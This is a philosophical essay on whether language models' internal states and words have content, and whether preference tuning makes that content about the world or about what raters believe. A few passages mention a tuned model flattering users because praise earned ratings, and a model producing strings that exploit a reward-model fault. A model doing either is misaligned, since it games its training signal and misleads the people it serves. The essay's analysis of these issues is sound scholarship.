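In Lucky Pre-Training, the second model goes through pre-training but not preference tuning, and by chance it ends up with the same parameters as the fully trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the second model's states have whatever content pre-training alone can provide, but that some states in the fully trained model owe their content to preference tuning, and the matching states in the second model lack that content.

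If this is right, testing a model's answers and examining its parameters would not be enough to discover its content. Examining the parameters might show that a state carries information about capitals and that the model uses it. To know whether the state has the function of carrying that information, we would also have to find out what training rewarded.

Some philosophers will find it hard to accept that two models with the same parameters could differ in this way. Dokic and Engel, for instance, give history only a secondary role. On a view like theirs, the untrained model could have beliefs about Australia if it also had desires that its answers could satisfy. But we would again have to find out whether it wanted to be accurate or to win approval.

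### Grindrod's objection that tuning is too marginal

Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure" and thinks it would be odd if it made the difference between having content and having none. OpenAI's GPT-3 worked impressively as a chatbot before any fine-tuning, and it outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks. He argues that people ask whether language models mean anything because the models perform so well, and that pre-training is responsible for most of that performance. He does not claim that only high-performing systems can have content.

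Grindrod also doubts that pre-training can supply the missing function. A model trained on text in an invented language whose words refer to nothing would plausibly learn to write convincing new text in that language. Success at prediction therefore does not require any relation to the world. He turns instead to theories of linguistic meaning, on which a model's words can be meaningful even if its internal states have no content of their own.

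Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the objection confuses what makes a model impressive with what gives its states content. Many simple organisms have internal states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive output without any such states. Preference tuning could therefore add little to a model's abilities and still introduce a new standard of correctness.

This reply succeeds against the objection as Grindrod states it. If a state's function depends on why the state persists, a short process can give it a new function. The objection is also weaker if pre-training gives some states content, since tuning then doesn't have to account for all of the model's content. The invented language does not rule that out, because its text has no subject matter and keeping track of the world could not help a model predict it. Ordinary English text depends partly on the facts people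 are writing about.

In a 2026 Brains Blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what language models can do. This only partly helps their case, because some of the newer fine-tuning relies on programs that check a model's answers, not on human preferences.

But part of Grindrod's worry remains. A model acquires much of its information in pre-training, and Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style. Suppose a state carrying information about capitals exists before tuning, and tuning changes only how strongly the model's answers depend on it. Then pre-training explains why the state exists, and it is less clear that tuning selected it.

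Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that selection can also maintain a state that already exists. Philosophers who count only recent selection think of functions this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière would still need evidence that tuning maintained the state because of the information it carries. The toy case assumes this, and the evidence would have to come from comparing real models before and after tuning.

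### Contents that match no human concept

The Brains Blog post leaves it more open whether a theory of content designed for animals and people suits neural networks at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the best theory for artificial networks may be substantially different. They would expect it to distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how a state can be wrong and identify which internal states have content. It should also help researchers predict what happens when they alter those states.

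They point out that newer AI systems make it harder to say what has the content. A system may combine a language model with a search tool, an external memory and a planning component. Content might belong to the model, to another component or to the whole system. The components may also have different training histories, so preference tuning could have given a function to some but not others.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that a model's contents are partly or fully "alien", meaning that they match no human concept. Training favours whatever features of the world help with prediction, reward or control, and these need not match human categories, even though people wrote the training text. Instead of a state that means "capital city", a model might have one that groups together the cities where ministers give speeches and ambassadors live. That state would still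 be about the world, but it would include The Hague, which isn't a capital, as well as Canberra.

Alien content would complicate the choice between the world-directed reading and the approval reading. A feature that matters for reward could be a fact about cities, a fact about raters, or some mixture that English has no word for. If it were a mixture, neither "Canberra is the capital" nor "most raters believe Canberra is the capital" would state the content accurately. We could still ask whether the state is wrong when it doesn't fit the facts or when it doesn't fit raters' opinions.

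### Truth and apparent truth

The argument from post-training depends most on the premise that ranking answers for truthfulness selects for truth rather than apparent truth. In the toy case, Coelho Mollo and Millière stipulate that the judges rank answers by how much truth they contain. Real judges can only choose the answer they believe is truer, as the rater in the Sydney example did. Cojocariu argues that raters in RLHF check answers against their own beliefs, so training selects for text that satisfies them.

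In training, an answer satisfies a judge's preference for truthfulness if it convinces her that it is true, even if it is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière's wording does not distinguish satisfying this preference from being truthful. They write that tuned states track the world so that the model's outputs "satisfy human preferences for truthfulness", and soon afterwards describe the same states as serving to generate truthful outputs.

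Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires the facts to explain the judges' marks, not just match them. Suppose the judges know nothing about capitals but, by luck, guess right every time. Their comparisons would be the same as those of well-informed judges, so the same DPO procedure would produce the same model. But the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia would not help explain why "Canberra" won. By the reasoning that Coelho Mollo and Millière apply to Lucky Pre-Training, tuning would therefore not give this model's states the function of tracking capitals.

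With competent judges, the facts explain the marks, but only through what the judges believe. We could say that tuning kept a state because it carried information about capitals, or about what the judges believe about capitals. Suppose the judges make 1,000 comparisons and get 50 wrong. If the errors are random slips, a state that tracks the facts agrees with the judges 950 times, and we couldn't expect any other state to do better. If the errors all come from misconceptions that the judges share, a state that tracks their beliefs could agree with them all 1,000 times, so tuning would tend to favour that state.

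A model that tracks the facts would give different answers from one that tracks raters' beliefs wherever raters share a misconception. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard traditional worries about exactly which content a state has as misguided, because they think of theories of content as scientific explanations. But this difference matters to a scientific explanation too, so their response does not remove the difficulty here.

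In the Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière's central claim is that when training selects a model's states for producing more accurate answers, the conditions for success depend on how the world is. That is hard to deny, but it applies to preference tuning only if training on human rankings selects for accurate answers rather than answers that raters think are accurate.

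## The argument that preference tuning ties content to what raters believe

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), starts from the same family of theories as Coelho Mollo and Millière but reaches a very different conclusion. According to its abstract, language models face serious and neglected difficulties in meeting the requirement about selection history. The states of a model that has only been pre-trained represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words tend to appear together. Fine-tuning then redirects the model's representations toward human beliefs, which reach it through the texts people write and their annotations of its answers.

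Raters' comparisons are one kind of annotation, so this conclusion supports the part of the approval reading that concerns what raters believe. By the same reasoning, the beliefs of people who write the sample answers developers often use for fine-tuning would count too.

The abstract gives these conclusions without the steps leading to them, so the argument below is a reconstruction and may differ from the paper's.

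1. An internal state represents something only if training kept the state because it carried information about that thing.
2. In pre-training, a prediction succeeds if it matches the next token in the text. Training therefore keeps states for the information they carry about which words go together.
3. In preference tuning, an answer succeeds if a rater marks it as better, and she marks it according to what she believes.
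4. When her belief is false, her mark follows the belief and not the fact.
5. The belief therefore explains the reward in every case, while the fact explains it only when it has shaped the belief.
6. So tuning keeps states for the information they carry about raters' beliefs, and those beliefs are what the states come to represent.

We can put the claim about explanation in terms of probability. If a rater approves exactly those answers that she believes, then:

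P(approval | belief, fact) = P(approval | belief)

Once we know what a rater believes, learning the facts doesn't change the probability that she will approve of a response. Statisticians say that her belief screens off the facts.

The final step is less secure, because later stages of training screen off the belief too. A misclick trains the model just as effectively as a considered choice, so the recorded mark screens off the rater's belief. In RLHF the language model is trained on the reward model's score, so the score screens off the mark. If a model's states always represented whatever screens off everything before it, a tuned model would represent only scores. Anyone who holds that tuned states represent human beliefs needs a reason to choose the belief rather than the fact or the score.

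*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) draws a more radical conclusion from a similar starting point. It argues that a language model has access to truths about the world only through the people who supply its training data and RLHF judgements, and that those people can easily distort them. It concludes that nothing guarantees that the model represents the world at all, and it turns to inferentialism, which explains a sentence's meaning through the inferences it takes part in. The ICML paper still holds that models have representations, but it gives a different account of what they are about. It also argues that a system can have competence relevant to the world, at least in the case of understanding, without having representations about the world. This seems right as far as usefulness goes, since a model whose states tracked what well-informed people believe about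 Australia would send a visitor to the right city.

### Frogs, flies and pellets

The choice between the fact and the belief is a version of an older problem about frogs. When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, cells in the frog's retina fire and it snaps at the fly. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, gives the usual account. If this firing helped ancestral frogs proliferate by carrying information about flies, then its function in present-day frogs is to carry that information, and it represents flies. Cojocariu notes that a frog whose detector fires at shadows or BB pellets (small metal shot) goes hungry.

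But a fly is also food and a small dark moving thing. Where frogs evolved, these three nearly always went together, so any of them can explain why the detector survived. The choice matters because it determines which snaps are mistakes.

| What the frog snaps at | If the state means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
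| An edible beetle | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| A pellet | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |

Finding an internal state that correlates with capital cities falls well short of showing that the state is about capital cities. Landau and Keren point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) that a brain state caused by a dog also correlates with the light the dog reflects and with the image on the retina. They also cite a warning from Gröger and colleagues that the bigger a neural network is, the more of its internal activity will correlate with any given property by accident.

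Unlike the frog's evolutionary history, which rarely included pellets, preference-tuning data can include questions on which the facts and the raters' beliefs disagree. On those questions, training rewards the answer that fits the belief, which gives us grounds for tying content to what raters believe rather than to the facts. On questions where every rater knows the facts, the training history gives us no grounds for choosing between the two, as in the frog's case.

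Cojocariu also contrasts the model with a frog, which both detects the fly and eats or starves as a result. In preference tuning, training selects the model, but by a standard that comes from the raters' contact with the world. He concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from the raters. That may be true, but a borrowed connection could still be a connection to the world, so we need a theory of where the content lies along the chain from the model through the raters to the world.

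### Four rival contents

Let p be a claim about the world, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". For the state behind a tuned model's answer, there are at least four candidate contents:

- p
- raters believe p
- raters will like this answer
- the reward model will score this answer highly

The four contents follow the steps by which a fact can affect training. The fact shapes what raters believe, their beliefs influence which answers they prefer, and their choices shape the reward model. When every step works, all four contents are true, so we need cases where a step fails to tell them apart. Suppose the model answers "Sydney", so that p is now the false claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, and training rewards the answer anyway.

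| Why training rewards "Sydney" | p | Raters believe p | Raters will like this answer | The reward model will score it highly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters share the misconception | False | True | True | True |
| Raters know the capital but enjoy the praise that comes with the answer | False | False | True | True |
| Raters would reject the answer, but the reward model overrates long answers | False | False | False | True |

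DPO has no separate reward model, so content about scores would become something like "answers of this kind won the recorded comparisons". The winning answers can still differ from the ones raters like, because the record includes raters' misclicks.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant proposes another rival view, that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic output that their makers construct, rather than representing the world directly. The proposal concerns what a whole model represents, in the sense in which a scientific model represents its target, so it doesn't specify what a particular internal state is about. Still, it resembles the contents about liking and scores, because in each case people set the standard of correctness for the text.

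### Theories that look at where a state comes from

On Dretske's theory, a state represents what it indicated when reward recruited it to control behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state indicates a condition only if the condition obtains and, given the state and certain background conditions, has a probability of one. Canberra was the capital of Australia throughout tuning, so that fact had a probability of one regardless of the model's state, and every state would meet this requirement. To apply the theory, we need a state that is active for some answers and not for others, such as one that is active when the city under consideration is the capital of the country in question.

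If raters never make mistakes about capitals, a state that indicates the facts about capitals also indicates what raters believe about them, and Dretske's theory gives no reason to choose between the two. If raters share misconceptions, no state can indicate both. Reward then does more to recruit a state that indicates the beliefs, if the network has one. So the theory can support the content p, rather than the content that raters believe p, only on subjects where raters are reliable, and even there it requires a further reason to prefer p.

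Dretske addressed a similar problem about bacteria whose internal magnets steer them down along the earth's magnetic field, away from surface water whose oxygen would harm them. The magnet's state could be about the field or the water. He suggested that a creature avoids this ambiguity if it can keep learning new signs of the same thing, because the thing itself is all the signs have in common. Raters have many signs of which city is a capital, including maps, school lessons and encyclopedias, so his suggestion would rule out a content such as "this encyclopedia names Canberra". But each sign has to change what a rater believes before it can affect her mark. The routes to her mark have both the fact and her belief in common, so his suggestion can't determine which one the content is about.

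According to Karen Neander's theory, a state represents what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but can't respond to nutritional value, so the frog's state represents a small, dark, moving thing. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore seen it correctly, even though it gets no food.

For a chat model, this approach probably favours none of the four candidates. The parts of the network that produce a state respond to the words in the prompt, not to events in Canberra or to raters, who are absent when a user asks a question. The content might be something like "the text asks for the capital of Australia", which is close to what the ICML paper attributes to pre-trained models. We could count the training process as part of the producing system, since it set the connections that the words now activate.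 The system would then have responded to raters' marks too, so their beliefs would become a candidate again.

It's unclear how much weight this result deserves, because Neander's theory is about perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is plausible that most concepts get their functions less directly than perceptual states do.

### Theories that look at how a system uses a state

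Ruth Millikan's theory ties a signal's meaning to what the signal's user needs to do its job. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau illustrates it with the alarm calls of monkeys. The monkeys run up trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. Running up a tree is the appropriate response if a leopard is about, so the leopard alarm means that a leopard is about. Millikan calls the monkey that gives the alarm the producer and the monkeys that respond to it the consumers. In the frog, the consumer is the machinery that catches and digests prey. It needs food, so on her theory the state means "food".

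The result for a chat model depends on what counts as the consumer. A user planning a tour of the world's capitals needs Canberra to be the capital, which favours p. But she normally plays no part in tuning, so the success of her tour doesn't help explain why the state persisted. Landau and Keren point to another kind of consumer, the later parts of the system that use a state for further processing. In a language model, later layers turn the state into words, and tuning reinforced those layers because the words won raters' approval. To approve, raters had to believe that Canberra was the capital. With these layers as the consumer, Millikan's theory favours "raters believe p".

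We should take a state's content to be the condition that explains why raters liked the answer, rather than "raters will like this answer", even though being liked is what success amounted to. Similarly, the leopard alarm means that there is a leopard, not that running into a tree will work. If a signal's content were simply that the response to it will succeed, the theory would be trivial, as Brandom accused Whyte's of being. For questions of fact, the condition that explains success is usually what raters believe. For a compliment, it is the raters' fondness for compliments, and a state that leads the model to give one could have content about their tastes.

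In Nicholas Shea's theory, the content of a system's state is the condition whose correlation with that state explains how the system achieves certain outcomes. The system must produce these outcomes reliably in varied circumstances, and some process, such as evolution or learning from feedback, must have stabilised them. Where several correlations contribute, Shea looks for the one that explains success without relying on another.

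If tuning stabilised true answers, p explains the model's success. If it stabilised approved answers, a correlation with the facts explains most of the success, but only because raters' beliefs tend to match the facts, so the correlation with those beliefs is the more direct explanation. Since the feedback in preference tuning depends on approval, Shea's theory, too, seems to favour "raters believe p". Developers could change this outside tuning by withdrawing models whose answers got users into trouble and building on the others, which would help to stabilise accuracy.

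*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies a similar test to structural correspondence, in which relations among a model's states match relations among things in the world. For example, a model's states for cities might have the same layout as the cities on a map. The paper argues that a correspondence gives a model content about the world only if the model's use of it explains success at a task, and it regards such content as a real empirical possibility for models trained on text. The choice of task also matters here. Many people imagine that Rome is well to the south of New York, though it is slightly further north. If the task is to satisfy raters who make this mistake, a correspondence with the layout they imagine explains the model's success.

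### When raters can check the answer

Defenders of the world-directed reading can reply that raters often approve an answer because it is true. A rater who looks up Australia's capital before answering chooses "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital. If the government moved to Sydney and reference works were updated, she would choose "Sydney". Her belief is a means by which the fact affects the reward. Light is likewise a means by which a fly affects a frog, but nobody concludes that the frog's state is about light.

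The reply works well for facts that raters actually check, and random errors don't undermine it. It also raises the right question about the ICML argument: why should the belief be the content when the light isn't?

The difference matters when the intermediate link misleads systematically. A frog that regularly snaps at nothing because of a trick of the light goes hungry, since the light affects what it detects but not whether it gets fed. But if a misconception regularly leads raters to prefer "Sydney" as Australia's capital, a model that gives that answer receives its full reward, because the raters' belief also determines whether the model succeeds. When raters err systematically, approval no longer depends on truth.

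Limiting the claim to answers that raters checked would require a distinction that the training signal doesn't record. A choice made after an hour in a library counts exactly as much as a guess. If a single internal state serves both the questions raters checked and those they guessed on, its history contains rewards for true answers and for popular mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories on which a state's content is whatever can cause it in a privileged type of situation, such as when conditions are optimal. But saying that only the true answers fix this state's content because conditions were optimal for them assumes that accuracy was the goal. Hattiangadi objected to Whyte's appeal to improved perception on much the same ground.

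### A device calibrated against a thermometer

Suppose a factory makes electronic temperature sensors and adjusts each one until its readings match those of a mercury thermometer. The finished sensor measures temperature, not the thermometer's readings, even though matching those readings was the only test it had to pass. If the thermometer reads two degrees too high, the sensor will too, and we would say that both are wrong about the temperature. Raters could likewise be the instrument developers use to calibrate a chat model. A model that picked up the raters' misconceptions would then be wrong about the world, just as they are.

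The sensor's high readings may count as errors because people make and use it to find out the temperature. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* develops this idea for AI. On its account, an AI system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a component has the function of doing whatever contributes to that, even if nobody knows how the component works. The abstract compares this to ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but on this view forming them was still the minerals' function, because it served the Romans' purpose in making the concrete. Similarly, a chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has that function whatever its training rewarded. A state that helps it answer them by carrying information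 about capitals would then represent capitals.

This protects the world-directed reading but gives up the claim that training history fixes content, so it can't support the argument from post-training. It also explains the model's content by appealing to people's intentions, which already have content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that functions derived from intentions cannot account for original intentionality, the kind of aboutness that can be explained without appealing to other intentional states. People also use chat models for company and amusement, which don't always call for accuracy.

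If we set the makers' purposes aside, the analogy holds only if the reference instrument responds to temperature and little else. Suppose the reference is a faulty thermometer that adds one tenth of the percentage humidity to the temperature, so that at 20 degrees and 50% humidity it reads 25. If the new device can detect only temperature, calibration produces a thermometer that reads too high. If it can also detect humidity, calibration will give humidity a weight of 0.1, and the device will match the faulty thermometer exactly. On a theory based on selection history, the device has a humidity component because responding to humidity produced readings that matched the reference. A language model resembles the device with both detectors, because its training text contains a great deal about what people believe and enjoy as well as about what is true. Humidity corresponds to the misconceptions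 and tastes that raters share.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's Brains Blog post, asks how a language model differs from a PID controller, a common feedback device that can hold an oven at a set temperature. He observes that people tune both and judge whether they succeed. One difference is that an engineer tuning the oven's controller can check a thermometer to see whether the oven is hot enough, while a rater may have only the model's answer to judge by.

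### Children who learn words through approval

Children learn words partly through approval. A toddler points at a dog and says "dog", and her mother smiles. When the toddler calls a sheep "dog", her mother corrects her. We don't conclude that the toddler's word means "what my mother calls a dog". If learning a word through approval always made its content about the person approving, children could hardly learn to talk about anything else.

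The reply shows that learning from approval is compatible with content about the world. But the toddler also has direct contact with dogs. She can see and stroke them, and a dog may bite her whatever her mother thinks of it. Cojocariu makes this point about the word "hot", which a child learns by being burned. A child whose parents always called hot stoves cold would soon disagree with them. Preference tuning includes nothing like the burn, so if raters share a mistake, no other feedback at that stage counters it.

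The comparison is harder to dismiss for things the child never encounters. Suppose her parents tell her that whales are fish and praise her for repeating it. Even if she has no other contact with whales, we would say she has a false belief about whales rather than a true belief about her parents. One explanation is that she wants to know what whales are and takes her parents' approval as evidence. A pupil, by contrast, might recite "whales are fish" only because he knows his examiner expects it. His sentence is false, but the belief that guided him may well be a true one about the examiner. We would already need to know a tuned model's goal to decide whether it is more like the child or the pupil, so the comparison with children doesn't refute the approval reading.

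### Canberra inside the rater's belief

A state about what raters believe can still refer to a city, as in the earlier example of the rater who thinks Sydney is the capital. We can see why by writing out the two contents for Canberra:

World-directed reading: Capital(Canberra, Australia)

Approval reading, for questions of fact: Believe(raters, Capital(Canberra, Australia))

The content "raters believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia" includes the content "Canberra is the capital of Australia", but the two have different truth conditions. If all the raters came to believe that Sydney was the capital while the government stayed in Canberra, the first would become false and the second would still be true. The approval reading therefore calls a model's truth conditions into question more directly than its reference. By the same reasoning, the conclusion of *Do LLMs Really Represent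 the World?* is compatible with a tuned model referring to cities, provided that the model represents beliefs about them.

Contents about liking and scores are narrower, because they concern only a text and the people or software that judge it.

Reference is also less secure if the model tracks sentences instead of beliefs. Raters mark pieces of text, so a state might track only whether they accept the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The content of that state would include "Canberra" only as a quoted word. Someone who knew no English could keep a list of the sentences that English speakers accept without realising that any of them was about a city. As long as raters accept exactly the sentences they believe, we can't tell from their marks whether a model tracks the sentences they accept or the beliefs they hold.

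According to Grindrod, a defender of teleosemantics would have to find functions in a language model that are directed at particular entities in the world, and representations of the world that help to fulfil those functions. A list of accepted sentences wouldn't qualify. A single state that the model used for questions about Canberra's weather, the road from Sydney and the seat of parliament would be more promising. But if that state existed before any rater compared two answers, raters' approval would not be what first connected it to the city.

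## Accounts on which reference does not depend on preference tuning

People used "Canberra" to name a city long before raters compared chat models' answers. Several philosophers think this history largely explains why the word names the same city when a chat model produces it. If they are right, whether the success condition is truth or approval has little effect on what a model's words refer to, although it may still affect how the model uses them.

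In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate into five positions. He separates reference from inferential meaning, which concerns relations between pieces of text. For example, buying a car implies buying a vehicle.

| Position | Do a pre-trained model's words refer? | Do a feedback-trained chatbot's words refer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | Models learn only patterns of word forms |
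| Inferential meaning only | No | No | Models learn how expressions relate to each other but not to things |
| Reference through structure | Yes | Yes | Relations among a model's states match relations among things |
| Reference through communication | Yes | Yes | Training text links the model to people who use the words to refer |
| Reference for chatbots only | No | Yes | Feedback from people supplies the missing link |

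Only the chatbots-only position makes reference depend on human feedback. Søgaard attributes it to a 2021 paper by Patrick Butlin and to Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2023 preprint. Grindrod reports that Butlin has since modified his view, and Coelho Mollo and Millière have since added their argument from pre-training. Butlin's original reason also had little to do with ranking answers. He thought chatbots would come to share our concepts because they rely heavily on what people tell them in conversation, whereas a rater's mark records only which answer she preferred.

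Søgaard finds the position that only chatbots can refer absurd. If a pre-trained model already handled dialogue so well that fine-tuning left its parameters unchanged, then on that position the chatbot would refer and the original would not, even though the two are identical. If people copied both models and shared them online, only the chatbot's copies would refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar result in Lucky Pre-Training, so this argument may not persuade them. They could also reply that tuning that changed nothing did not select anything. Søgaard holds that both pre-trained models and chatbots can refer, partly through their internal structure and partly through their links to human speakers.

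### Names passed on through a speech community

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend the communication view in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, illustrate it with an example adapted from that paper. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved that result, but it is still about Peano. Lucy can refer to Peano because she picked up his name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models can do the same, since their training text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

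A model that learns from a mistaken rater to answer "Sydney" is in much the same position as Lucy. Rewarding the answer changes the model's statements about Sydney, but the answer is wrong because "Sydney" still names the same city, which is not the capital. Preference tuning might strengthen the model's ties to a speech community, since raters are speakers who respond to its words. But on Mandelkern and Linzen's account, the training text has already provided the history that reference needs.

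Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* develops the argument from Saul Kripke's theory of names. On that theory, someone first gives a thing its name, and other speakers then pass the name along. A later speaker can refer to the thing while knowing almost nothing about it. Koch's conclusion concerns what the words in a model's output refer to, not what the model intends to refer to. He assumes that language models have no mental states.

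This assumption seems to create a problem, because Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not refer to the emperor when calling the aardvark. Koch replies that this intention serves to keep the name's use continuous. People need it when they first borrow a name, but afterwards they keep referring to the same thing unless they decide to use the name differently. Pre-training can secure the same continuity in a model without any intention, because it shapes the model to use words as they are used in its training texts. Koch extends the argument from names to words for kinds, such as "water" and "money".

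RLHF has no role in Koch's explanation, since borrowing takes place in pre-training, but it could interfere with reference. Koch acknowledges that developers could in principle train an AI system to depart from human usage. If a developer named its assistant "Sydney" and rewarded the model for using that name for itself, this would be like naming the aardvark, and "Sydney" would refer to the assistant in those answers. The rater who thinks Sydney is the capital doesn't give the name a new referent, because she uses it for the same city as everyone else.

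Koch also considers Gareth Evans's theory that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information people associate with it. On this theory, reference can shift without anyone intending it to. If people hear reports about Australia's parliament and wrongly attach them to Sydney, some of the information associated with "Sydney" comes from Canberra, but most of it, such as what people say about the harbour and the beaches, still comes from Sydney. Preference tuning would have to replace much of that information before the name changed its reference, and a mistake about the capital would not be nearly enough.

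Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a difficulty for theories of this kind. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of a model's information about the name, the model would seem to refer to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. The theory can avoid this only if it lets the conversation help determine which Muhammad the model refers to.

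Søgaard worries instead that a causal link to text is too easy to obtain, since even a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have one. Koch partly answers this by requiring training to preserve how people use a word, because such a model would not have learned to use any words. But on his account, reference then depends on what the model learned as well as on where its data came from.

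### Models as consumers of an existing language

Grindrod thinks fine-tuning is too marginal to give a model's states content, but he still thinks the model's words are meaningful. He argues that we should assess those words with theories of language, since a speaker of a public language relies on meanings that other people have already established.

One of these theories comes from Evans's later work. Each name belongs to a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Producers deal with the thing directly and can add to the practice, while consumers rely on information others have supplied. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" but can still refer to him. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. He cites studies in which pre-trained models such as BERT and GPT-2 showed promise at sorting names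 in a text into people, places and organisations, which suggests that they had stored the relevant kind of information.

Tuning could add to that information. A rater who lives in Canberra is a producer for the name "Canberra", so her ratings might correct an error the model had learned from careless writers. But raters are probably consumers too for most of the names they judge. Their mistakes need not affect reference, because a naming practice can contain falsehoods about the thing named. Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular practice. Grindrod drops this condition and accepts that he then needs another explanation of how ambiguous words get one meaning rather than another.

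Grindrod also applies Ruth Millikan's theory of language. On her view, people keep copying words and grammatical forms from earlier uses because they serve both speakers and hearers. Declarative sentences, for instance, persist partly because they give hearers beliefs. They do this by corresponding to possible states of affairs, and this correspondence gives them their truth conditions. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand has not used it, because the words' function had nothing to do with the ant's path. Grindrod argues that this function does help explain a language model's output, since the model has analysed an enormous record of what people use words for.

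After preference tuning, a model may also produce a word because raters liked it. For example, it may call a user's question "brilliant" because praise earned high ratings. The word still belongs to its lineage, since human flatterers choose "brilliant" for a similar reason, and it pleases people because of what it means. The lineage might be broken if tuning taught the model to produce a nonsensical string that exploited a fault in the reward model, because the words' ordinary function would no longer help explain why they appeared.

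Millikan's approach can therefore give a sentence and the internal state that produces it different contents. If the network's later layers are the state's consumer, the state's content on her theory seems to be "raters believe that Canberra is the capital". The English sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" still has its ordinary truth condition, whatever raters think.

### Reference from designers' intentions

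*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* agrees with Koch that a model's names can refer but rejects his explanation. It argues that a language model uses internet posts as data about which words follow which, rather than taking them in as sentences about people and places. Similarly, someone might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy without considering what the philosophers meant.

The paper supports this description partly with ChatGPT's own account of how it works. That is weak evidence because the model has no special access to its workings, and one of the ChatGPT replies reproduced in the paper includes this caveat. The comparison with counting is more persuasive against the idea that causal contact with meaningful text is enough than against Koch's full view, because a count of "and" does not preserve anyone's way of using the word.

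*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* instead traces reference to the people who design and use a system. In one example, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account and receive automated messages from their bank. Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The shared purposes of the bank and its customers determine which Samuel it is about. Similarly, a thermostat's display of 70.3°F expresses a truth about the temperature because its makers designed it to. On this view, a language model's sentences can be true or false because its designers meant it to produce true and relevant answers.

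Tuning would then be one way designers carry out their intention. If tuning made the model flatter raters instead, the model would be like a thermostat with a faulty sensor, whose display is still about the temperature. If a developer designed a model purely to please people, however, it would be harder to say that the designers' purpose gave its sentences the function of being true. The names in those sentences might still refer, as names do in flattery, but the explanation would have to rely more on the public language than on the designers' interest in truth.

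### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. On their view, neither a community's use of a word nor a designer's plan is enough to give a model's words meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main examples are ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a baseball bat, and everyone around her assumes she means a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention helped to determine what "bat" meant, even though her listeners' interpretation was more natural. They extend the point to all language, because any string of sounds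 or letters could belong to many possible languages, and a speaker must somehow connect with the conventions of one of them.

The intentions they require need not be conscious or complicated. Sita has an implicit intention to talk about the animal if a thought containing her concept of that animal leads her to speak. They argue that a language model cannot meet even this condition, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. This is true of the initial vector, but Grindrod explains that the transformer networks behind current models then adjust each word's vector to fit the surrounding text, so "bat" gets different vectors in a story about caves and a report on cricket. This weakens their argument about ambiguity, although sensitivity to context isn't by itself an intention.

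Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not think that human feedback helps. They describe fine-tuning as more of the same training on specialised data, with people sometimes deciding which completion is correct. They argue that the model learns only to predict tokens throughout, so the only intention it could have is to predict them. Their description fits RLHF poorly, because RLHF rewards the model based on a score for the whole answer and gives it no correct next token to predict. Correcting the description does not refute their conclusion, however, since a model that learned to win approval might at most intend to win approval, not to say that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

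Their definition of an implicit intention might nevertheless allow a model to have one. If an internal state already meant that Canberra is the capital, and that state led the model to say so, the model would seem to have what Sita has. The disagreement would then again be about whether training gives internal states content. On the approval reading, the state would be about raters' beliefs, so it would not mean quite what the sentence means.

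Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the apparent meaning of chatbot answers as "ersatz" meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the answers. Readers can still learn from them. Raters presumably read the answers in the same way, so preference tuning could favour strings for what people take them to mean, even if the strings mean nothing by themselves.

Mandelkern and Linzen would reply that any intention needed for reference must be very slight, perhaps just a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They see no clear argument either way on whether models can have such an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that this general intention would not settle whether someone who says "bat" means the animal or the club. That is a good reason to doubt that a community's use of a word always fixes its reference, but a weaker reason to deny that "Canberra"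 refers to anything in a model's answer, since the name has one well-known bearer.

### Referring, describing and asserting

Referring is only part of what a speaker does in telling someone that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two conditions for making an assertion:

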